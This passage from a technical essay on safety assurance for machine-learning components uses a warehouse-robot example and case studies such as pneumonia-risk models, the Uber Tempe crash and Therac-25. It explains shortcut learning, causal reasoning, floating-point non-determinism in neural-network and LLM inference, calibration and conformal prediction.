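Engineers who call learned algorithms correlational are referring to failures like that of detector A, which missed a worker who wasn't wearing a high-visibility jacket. Jackets correlate with people only where a rule about clothing applies. The laser scanner's readings also correlate with the presence of an object, but they do so because objects reflect light, which happens in the same way in every warehouse.

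### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Association* questions are about how likely *Y* is when someone observes *X*, written *P*(*Y* | *X*). *Intervention* questions are about how likely *Y* is if someone sets *X*, written *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)). *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened if *X* had been different, given what actually happened.

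Suppose half of a warehouse's blind corners have mirrors. Robots have near misses with people on 1% of passes at the corners with mirrors and on 3% at the others. The manager wants to know whether mirrors at the remaining corners would help. If all the corners are equally busy and the mirrors prevent two thirds of near misses, new mirrors will cut the rate at those corners from 3% to 1%. If the existing mirrors have no effect and the corners that have them are just quieter, the rate will stay at 3%. Both explanations fit the records exactly, and longer records of the same kind won't help the manager choose between them.

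According to the causal hierarchy theorem, cited in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), even someone who knew every observed probability exactly could almost never answer all questions about interventions.

The manager could move the mirrors to randomly chosen corners. Suppose the near-miss rate is then 2% with or without a mirror. This answers the question about intervention, but not the counterfactual question of whether a particular near miss at a corner with a mirror would have happened without it. It would have if mirrors affect nobody. But perhaps on 2% of passes someone steps out only if there is a mirror to distract them, and on another 2% someone steps out only if there is no mirror to warn them. The experiment would then give the same result, but the near miss would not have happened without the mirror.

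The first level is enough for a detector, which estimates the probability of a person given an image, as long as the images keep coming from the same source. When visitors arrive without jackets, the effect is the same as if someone had intervened on people's clothing, and the learned probability may no longer be right. Richens and Everitt treat many distribution shifts as interventions on the process that produces the data.

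The detector does not have to use causes in the strict sense. A human outline in an image is an effect of the person's presence, but it is a good clue because the optics that produce it stay the same from one warehouse to the next.

### How a good test picks the worse detector

Suppose that the team has two detectors. One relies on body shape and the other on jackets, and their accuracy is as follows:

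| Detector | Images from the training warehouses | Images from a warehouse where visitors wear no jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 90% | 90% |
| Jackets | 98% | 60% |

The team tests both detectors on 1,000 held-out images from the training warehouses. The shape detector makes about 100 errors and the jacket detector about 20, so the team chooses the jacket detector. In the other warehouse, the jacket detector makes about 400 errors in 1,000 images, four times as many as the shape detector. A million test images from the training warehouses would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice, but 50 from the other warehouse would probably reveal the problem.

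The figure of 60% also understates the danger. If half of the images show people and the detector still recognises 98% of the pallets, it recognises only 22% of the people.

Training tends to lead to the same choice the team made. Suppose that a network can use both clues, that their errors are independent, that each clue is equally reliable for people and pallets, and that people and pallets are equally common. If an object has a human outline but no jacket, the outline gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a person, and the missing jacket gives odds of 49 to 1 against. The combined odds are 49 to 9 against, or about 5 to 1. A network that makes as few training errors as possible will therefore follow the jacket whenever the clues disagree, so its decisions will be the same as if it ignored the outline. Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* when a network learns a clue that works on the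 training data instead of the one its designers intended.

Relying on a shortcut can even be the better choice on average. If a fraction *q* of the robot's images come from the warehouse with visitors, the jacket detector is more accurate overall as long as

$$0.98(1-q) + 0.60q > 0.90$$

which is true for *q* below 21%. A company that only wanted to count people could reasonably choose it. For a safety function, the average hides the fact that most of the danger falls on the visitors.

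### Evidence from hospitals

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A rule-based system trained on one of the project's datasets learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below average.

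The models had correctly estimated the risk for asthmatics who receive the usual care. The hospitals needed to know the risk if they sent these patients home, which is a question about an intervention. The researchers decided against the networks because they could correct the asthma error but had no way of finding others of the same kind. They instead used logistic regression, a simpler model that had learned the same pattern but whose weight for asthma they could change by hand.

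Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate interpretable model on one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. On the 4,352 kept for testing, its AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for loan defaults, was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It too associated asthma with a lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Making the model interpretable did not stop it from learning the misleading correlation, but people could easily see and remove it. The test score did not reveal the problem because the pattern also held for the test patients. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

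Networks can also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the patient. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

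Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

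Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia rate in the training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks performed better at the hospitals they were trained on and worse elsewhere. Because the experiment was designed so that nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that the imbalance caused the networks to use the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the drop in performance is less certain, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Performance at a new hospital was significantly worse in only three of the study's five main comparisons.

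### When a system copies an expert

In *imitation learning*, a network learns to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded situations. The network can cause a distribution shift itself, because its actions replace the expert's and change what it sees next.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera can see a light on the dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has less information but drives better, because it has to react to the pedestrian instead.

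They reproduced this effect in control tasks and video games by adding the expert's previous action to the input, for example as a number in the corner of the screen. Networks given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the networks with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse.

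Wang and colleagues had found similar results in a realistic driving simulator. Giving a network the car's past positions improved its predictions on recorded driving, but cut the distance the car drove by 46% and raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision figures varied widely, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on interventions. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset either by asking an expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by letting the network act with different subsets and comparing the results. For a warehouse robot, asking an expert is practical, but letting the robot act on wrong guesses about which inputs matter is not, at least near people.

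Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025. *GABRIL* (2025) describes causal confusion as common in neural networks and uses records of where human experts looked to guide training. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup. If the cup is always beside a bowl in the demonstrations, the robot may learn to find the bowl and reach next to it, which fails if someone moves the bowl.

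### Inputs that are not causes can still help

Giving a model only inputs that cause the outcome, as Varshney suggests, did not improve results when Nastl and Hardt tested it in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They compared models on 16 datasets, according to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025). Models that used every available input did at least as well as those restricted to causal inputs, both on familiar data and on data from new settings, and did better on at least one of the two.

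Reddy and colleagues explain this by hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose that the team trains a model to predict stopping distance from load, and that nobody has measured how well the floors grip:

| Warehouse | Floor | Load | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth, grey | 50 kg | 1.4 m |
| 1 | Smooth, grey | 100 kg | 1.6 m |
| 2 | Rough, green | 150 kg | 1.0 m |
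| 2 | Rough, green | 200 kg | 1.2 m |

In each warehouse, another 100 kg adds 0.4 m to the stopping distance. But a straight line fitted to all four measurements shows another 100 kg reducing it by 0.24 m, because the heavier loads happen to be on the rougher floor. In a third warehouse with a smooth grey floor, a robot carrying 150 kg needs 1.8 m to stop, but the line predicts 1.24 m, which is dangerously short.

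Load affects stopping distance, yet a model that uses only load gets even the direction of its effect wrong. The floor's colour has no effect on braking, but it shows which kind of floor the robot is on. A model with both inputs learns that load adds 0.4 m per 100 kg and predicts the correct 1.8 m. But if someone later paints a smooth floor green, the same model will predict 1.0 m. Colour is a useful substitute for grip only while the two stay linked, so the best solution is to measure grip itself.

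Other recent results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on intensive-care patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones. The model did well with only causal variables, but better with non-causal ones added. But in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), a method designed to remove non-causal features had the lowest error after the data shifted in 6 of 10 tests on chemical reactions. In one of these tests, a rival method had lower error on familiar data (4.10 compared with 4.41) but higher error after the shift (5.74 compared with 5.53).

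The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Nastl and Hardt compared average performance over naturally occurring shifts, such as differences between places, and many non-causal links persist through such shifts. The critical-care paper also proves that, under its assumptions, using only causal variables gives the best worst-case performance. A safety engineer usually cares more about the worst case. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore a weaker argument for including non-causal inputs in a safety function than in a sales forecast, though it does show that removing them is not automatically safer.

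### What robustness implies about a model

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove that any system able to cope with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training method. Their result also challenges the contrast between causal and learned algorithms.

A small example shows how someone could recover causal knowledge just by watching what a system does. A robot has to decide whether to stop at a doorway. An unnecessary stop costs 1 unit and hitting a person costs 99, so the robot should stop if the probability of a person is above 1%. Nobody can come through while the door is shut. An observer now tells the robot that someone will force the door open with probability *r* and otherwise hold it shut, and raises *r* slowly from 0. Suppose that the robot starts to stop at *r* = 0.2. If the robot chooses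 optimally, then

$$0.2 \times P(\text{person} \mid \text{do(door open)}) = 0.01$$

so this probability is 5%. The observer has learned the effect of an intervention from the point at which the robot changed its decision.

The proof applies this idea to every variable that affects the outcome, including those the system cannot observe. If the system chooses optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the whole network of causes and all the probabilities in it. If its choices are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate version. The system's *regret* is the difference between the best possible expected result and its own. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments.

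Three conditions limit what this means for the robot:

- The system has to cope with interventions on all the relevant variables. Passing a test in three warehouses comes nowhere near this.
- The system's decision must not change the environment that determines the result. This is true of classifying an image, but not of steering, which affects what the robot meets next. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem extends to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims this extension.
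- The best decision has to depend on the environment. A robot that should stop in every situation needs no causal model.

The theorem also assumes that the system is told which shift has occurred. This makes the system's task easier, so the result also applies to systems that handle shifts without this information.

A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concludes that general agents, which can pursue many different goals, contain models of their environment.

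These results refute the claim that learned algorithms can only track correlations. But they do not help the team show that its detector has learned causes, because the team would first have to establish that the detector is robust to the shifts, which is what the safety case is trying to prove. The theorem also supports the critics in one respect, because it implies that if the training data cannot determine the causal structure, no training method can guarantee this robustness without further assumptions. Detectors A and B were a small example of this problem.

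Language models are harder to judge, because the text they learn from is full of statements about causes. A model may answer correctly that ice lengthens a car's braking distance just because many people have written it. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that such models had the best scores on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning causally. Questions about an invented machine, whose parts affect each other in ways that no text describes, would be a better test.

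Experiments on a model's internal signals provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. The model was therefore using more than correlations between successive moves. However, every Othello game follows the same fixed rules, and there are no such rules about what people wear in a warehouse.

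### Why a safety case needs causes

Safety engineers ask questions at all three of Pearl's levels. A *fault tree* starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could lead to it. For the robot to hit someone, a person must be in its path, and both the network and the laser guard must miss them. Preventing any one of these conditions would therefore prevent the collision, which is a claim about interventions. Every choice of safety measure also depends on such a claim. A team that judged the mirrors only by the near-miss records could spend its budget on mirrors that have no effect.

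Accident investigation depends on counterfactuals. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, a natural question was whether the car would have stopped if Uber had left Volvo's braking system switched on.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies this kind of analysis to learned components. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, produces an *insufficiency*, meaning a lasting weakness in the model. A *triggering condition* in the input then exposes the weakness and leads to an error. The error becomes a failure if nothing else in the system corrects it. In the warehouse, the chain could look like this:

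| Step | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Everyone in the training images wears a jacket | Collect images of people in other clothes |
| Insufficiency | The network relies on jackets | Test the network on people without them, and retrain it |
| Triggering condition | A visitor enters without a jacket | Hand out jackets at the door |
| Error | The network classifies the visitor as a pallet | Compare its answer with that of another sensor |
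| Failure | The robot drives towards the visitor | Let the laser guard stop the robot |

Engineers can work through such a chain forwards, asking what each weakness could lead to, or backwards from a failure found in testing. Burton argues that a measured failure rate is typically not enough by itself, because a model's failures are not spread evenly over its inputs. Engineers need to understand what causes the failures to choose the right tests and to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

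The safety case requires causal knowledge about the network in this chain, but the network itself does not need to understand causes. A detector that relies only on correlations could be acceptable if engineers knew which ones it used and could ensure that they held throughout the operating domain. However, engineers usually cannot list these correlations.

Conventional code can also depend on correlations. Suppose a robot raises an alarm when its motor draws more than 12 amps, because maintenance records show that motors with worn bearings usually did. The rule is short, and engineers can trace it to a requirement. But in a cold store, thick grease may push healthy motors above 12 amps, and on light duties a motor with a badly worn bearing may never draw that much. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness, because it relied on a sensor reading that no longer matched the wings' angle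 to the oncoming air when the sensor was faulty.

An engineer can read the 12-amp rule and ask what else could raise the current, but nobody can read the corresponding assumption in a network's weights. DNV's proposal to combine causal models with data-driven ones would make more of these assumptions visible, but mainly in tasks where engineers already know the physics.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

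A frozen network makes causes easier to study because engineers can run it again with a single change. After an accident, investigators could edit a jacket into the recorded image and see whether the network would have recognised the person. This answers a counterfactual question about the network, but it doesn't show what the person would have done if the robot had slowed down.

Before the robot enters service, the team could photograph 300 people, each in the same position with and without a jacket. If removing the jacket never changes a correct answer into a miss, the team can be 95% confident that it would do so for fewer than 1 in 100 people in similar conditions. For learning assurance, this suggests requiring that clothing in the data vary independently of whether a person is present. Engineers who prefer a known structure could use the same test to check whether they have removed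 the shortcut.

However, the team can only vary the features it thinks of. One of the hospital systems that Zech and colleagues studied stored X-rays from the emergency department with inverted colours. A network separated them from the inpatient X-rays without error, but the researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images.

Testing in new warehouses can reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed. The team could train on all its warehouses except one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each warehouse. The sample size is then the number of warehouses, however many images each provides. If a detector works in all of 10 new warehouses chosen at random, the team can be 95% confident only that it would fail in no more than 26% of warehouses. To lower that limit to 5%, the detector would have to work in all of 59.

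Such tests could also settle much of the general dispute. If networks trained in many warehouses stayed accurate in nearly all new ones, including some where the team had deliberately changed clothing, lighting and floor markings, it would be misleading to call them merely correlational. If their accuracy regularly fell sharply after one of these changes while they still scored well on held-out images, the critics would be right about these networks, and the safety claim would have to rest on something else, such as the laser guard.

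## In what sense are learned algorithms non-deterministic?

If the laser rule stops the robot for an object at 1.0 m today, it will do the same tomorrow. Safety arguments rely on this, because a passed test is weaker evidence if the next run could end differently. Safety engineers disagree about whether a learned component can offer the same assurance. The IET guide calls the product of training "a deterministic algorithm", although elsewhere it calls AI outputs probabilistic. EUROCAE says on its working group's page that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

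### Five meanings of the word

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because engineers use "non-deterministic" for at least five things:

| Meaning | What it looks like in the warehouse | Effect of freezing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random training | Two detectors trained on the same images miss different workers | Removes it |
| Varying results | The same frozen detector gives the same image a score of 0.5000001 on one run and 0.4999999 on the next | None, but engineers can often remove it in other ways |
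| Deliberate sampling | A language model picks its words partly at random when it reports a fault | None, but engineers can fix the random numbers |
| Probabilistic output | The detector reports "person, 0.9" | None |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can tell in advance whether the detector will recognise a worker carrying a ladder | None |

An algorithm is deterministic if the same input and internal state always give the same output. A frozen model can violate this only if its computations give different results between runs or if it deliberately samples its output. A score of 0.9 may express a probability, but it is still a fixed number. Similarly, a detector's output on a new image can surprise its developers and still be identical every time the detector processes that image.

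The IET guide is therefore right that training produces a deterministic algorithm, and its chapter on algorithms is mostly about the loss of predictability. EUROCAE does not explain its phrase, but it probably also means unpredictability, because its planned standard covers only frozen models. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues mean something different, since they attribute the randomness mainly to training.

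### Two training runs, two detectors

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the training examples in random order. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments, only two were measurably less accurate than the best of their group. Yet the networks in a group disagreed on the diagnosis for 1.2% of images in the most consistent group (blood cells) and 50% in the least consistent (breast ultrasounds). One dissenter among the 50 counted as disagreement, so two networks picked at random would disagree less often.

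*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found disagreement even among images that the networks had classified correctly, so it is not confined to difficult images.

This is the underspecification described earlier, and it does not prevent us from assessing a particular frozen detector. The 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment also differed, because different people wrote them, but that did not make any of the finished programs non-deterministic.

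### Why a frozen network can give two answers

Rounding, which can undermine a proof about a network, can also make its answers vary, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 0.1 = 0.1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 0.1) = 0$$

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to −10²⁰ changes nothing.

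Graphics processors (GPUs) change the order of addition when they split a sum among several cores. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If one core adds them in turn, each 1004 rounds back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If two cores take half each, they get 1000 and 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. Each method gives the same result every time, but a program that switches between the two will give different results.

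The hardware and software can also determine the order. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites an experiment by Schlögl and colleagues in which a model's outputs changed with the choice of processor instructions, or of the GPU's method for convolution (the main operation in many image networks). The outputs differed between types of computer and sometimes within one type. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports running 87,840 test models on several makes of hardware. The outputs differed from the reference for 0.2% of the models on AMD hardware and for 14.1% on Macs. One case was non-deterministic in the strictest sense, because 10,000 runs with identical inputs produced three different outputs.

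### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes by choosing one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the *temperature*. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at *T* = 1 and an 88% chance at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so no deliberate randomness remains.

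In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues tested whether setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output repeatable. They gave a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

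Thinking Machines Lab attributes such variation in language models to other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a *batch*, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same question can get a different answer when the server is busier. The server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but an individual user cannot see or control those. Many engineers instead blame GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the operations language models use to produce text normally add numbers in an order that does not depend on which core finishes first. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-for-bit identical results.

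Making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with this change instead of 26.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware, running four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit format BF16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. But the wording of the model's answers differed between configurations for more than 90% of those 500 problems, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit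 arithmetic.

Calculating with 32 bits doubles the time and memory needed. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by a third by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. They attribute the differences to the order in which threads finish, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. Their results do not show which explanation is right, since changing the batch size or the number of GPUs would alter the order of addition either way.

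Later work has reduced the slowdown from making output repeatable, and has shown that repeatability is easy to overestimate. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the slowdown averaged 34% with two of the three software options. LMSYS also made deliberate sampling repeatable by calculating the random numbers from a user-supplied seed, so the same prompt and seed give the same text even above temperature zero. But Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that when a server handled 11 requests and only one needed a repeatable answer, its total output fell by 56%, because all 11 had to use the slower method. They propose producing text the fast way, recalculating it in a fixed order before the user sees it, and going back to the last matching token if the two versions differ.

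Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse calculations from an earlier request. They call a system deterministic only if the same prompt and random seed give bit-for-bit identical scores despite all these variations. With a Llama model, one configuration of LMSYS's software passed every test that varied the batch, but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing the same text in one pass. With a Gemma model, none of the four "deterministic" configurations they tried was fully repeatable. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved its repeatability under stated assumptions about the compiler and hardware, but it is slower than ordinary servers. They note that a system can meet their definition and still calculate the wrong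 scores.

For a safety case, the practical risk is that engineers test a model on one computer and install it on another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, gave a medical language model the same questions on one GPU and on two. Its output differed for 25.5% of the 48,622 questions in one collection and 45.8% of the 16,407 in another. Engineers therefore cannot assume that test results from one installation hold for the other, although a different output is not always a different diagnosis and the comparison does not show which answer was better.

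### What rounding does to the robot

Language models are unusually sensitive to rounding because they make many decisions in a row, each of which affects the next. If every token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying the same. The robot's detector makes one decision per image, and that decision does not affect the next one.

Suppose rounding can shift the robot's score for an image by up to 0.000001 in either direction. The decision changes only if the score is that close to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects 2 images in a million, or about one every 14 hours at ten images a second. The robot would have been nearly as likely to get such an image wrong without rounding.

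Even this variation is mostly avoidable. A robot that processes its own images one at a time always has a batch size of one, and the team can keep the processor, software version and convolution method constant. If a fleet sends its images to a shared server, however, the batch size varies, and the same image can produce different outputs, as happens with language models.

Wang and colleagues also tested image classifiers, but they searched for tiny changes to each image that would make two installations give different results. For ResNet-18, a small network of a common type, they succeeded with 21% to 27% of images. Ordinary images would cause far fewer differences, since they haven't been altered to produce them. Running a few sensitive layers at higher precision reduced the success rate for ResNet-18 to zero on two GPUs.

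### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

A detector's score is useful as a probability only if it matches how often the detector is right. Engineers call this property *calibration*. If 1,000 detections carry a score of 0.9 and 900 are right, the detector is calibrated at that score. If only 800 are right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Engineers sort *n* detections into groups with similar scores, compare the accuracy of each group with its average score, and average the differences:

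$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose the detector also makes 3,000 detections with a score of 0.6 and gets 1,800 right. That group is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is ¼ × 0.10 = 0.025. A reader who saw only this figure might not guess that, at its highest score, the detector is wrong twice as often as it should be.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were often badly overconfident. They also found a simple correction called temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's internal scores by a single number, the *T* in the formula above, chosen using held-out images. With *T* = 2, a 73% score falls to 62%. In one of their networks, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from about 17% to about 1%. It never changes which label has the highest score,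 so it improves the network's calibration without affecting its accuracy.

Calibration on familiar images does not guarantee calibration on others. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested networks on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other changes. Networks with temperature scaling became much worse calibrated as the changes grew, while averaging the scores of several separately trained networks was the most robust to these changes. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some newer image models were both more accurate and better calibrated, including on changed images, but calibration still generally worsened as the changes grew. Calibration also depends on chance in training. *MVC-Bench* (2026) trained medical models that combine images and text from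 three random seeds each, and the ECE varied considerably between seeds for some models and little for others.

The jacket detector described earlier shows why shift is a problem. It was right for 98% of images in its training warehouses but only 60% in warehouses where visitors wore no jackets. If its scores averaged 0.98 in both places, because a missing jacket did not lower them, the detector would go from perfectly calibrated on average to overconfident by 38 percentage points, and the robot could not detect the change from the scores.

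### The guarantee from conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 99%, even if the scores are not calibrated.

To apply it to the robot, the team takes 999 labelled images that it did not use for training. For each image, it calculates 1 minus the score of the correct label, so a high number means a bad prediction. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 990th, which might be 0.85. For a new image, the set includes every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If "person" scores 0.3 and "pallet" 0.7, the set contains both, and the robot stops because it cannot rule out a person.

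If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its prediction is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, from best to worst. The correct label can fall outside the set only if the prediction is among the worst 10, which has a 1% probability. This argument works for any network, even a useless one, though a useless network's sets would nearly always contain both labels.

Statisticians call the necessary assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new images together would make no statistical difference. The assumption fails when visitors arrive without jackets. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee for some shifts by giving more weight to the old images that resemble the new ones. But the developers need to know how much the frequency of each kind of image has changed,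 and the relation between images and labels has to stay the same.

Even without a shift, the 1% error rate is an average over all objects. If 5% of the objects are people, the detector could make all its errors on them and miss 20% of the people. The team can prevent this by using only images of people to set the limit for "person", but guaranteeing at most 1 miss in 1,000 then requires at least 999 such images, and 1 in a million requires 999,999. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. With a 1% target and 999 calibration images, the real error rate for a particular set would usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

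Conformal prediction can therefore make a detector more cautious by a known amount, but supporting a claim of a very low failure rate still requires enormous amounts of data.

### The changing classifications in Tempe

A conventional component that acts on uncertain labels as if they were facts can turn small errors into a serious failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a case in its 2019 report on the Uber crash in Tempe. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was then about 110 m away, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 m. The car's software classified her as follows:

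| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

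The changing labels were dangerous because whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict where it would go. Suppose someone crossing the road is 6.0 m from the car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 m from it. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 m/s, so the person will reach the path in another 3.8 seconds. If the label changes in between, the software has only the second position and cannot calculate a speed, so it treats the person as stationary and predicts that they will stay out of the car's path.

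Two other design decisions made things worse. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it designed the software to wait one second before acting when it recognised a dangerous situation. The software began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety management, so the classifications were only part of the cause. They are still a good test of the word "non-deterministic", because they did not require a random number or a rounding error, and the same recording could have produced the same labels every time. The network gave different labels for slightly different inputs, and conventional code treated each label as certain. The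 instability would have been much less dangerous if the code had kept the positions when the label changed and planned for several possible labels at once.

### Variation in conventional software

The behaviour of conventional systems can be just as hard to reproduce. If the laser scanner's readings have a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, an object at 1.21 m will appear to be within a 1.20 m limit on about 16% of scans. The robot's behaviour at that distance therefore varies, even though its rule is deterministic. Some conventional route planners also build a path from randomly chosen points, so they find a different path on each run unless engineers fix the random seed.

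Timing is a more dangerous source of non-determinism. Programs often run several threads at once, and interrupts (signals that make the processor leave its current task) can arrive at any moment. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, 1993) traces two of the accidents to an operator who corrected a setting within about eight seconds, while another part of the program was still positioning the magnets. The program missed the correction. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the error at first because they typed too slowly. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising the sequence until they were fast enough.

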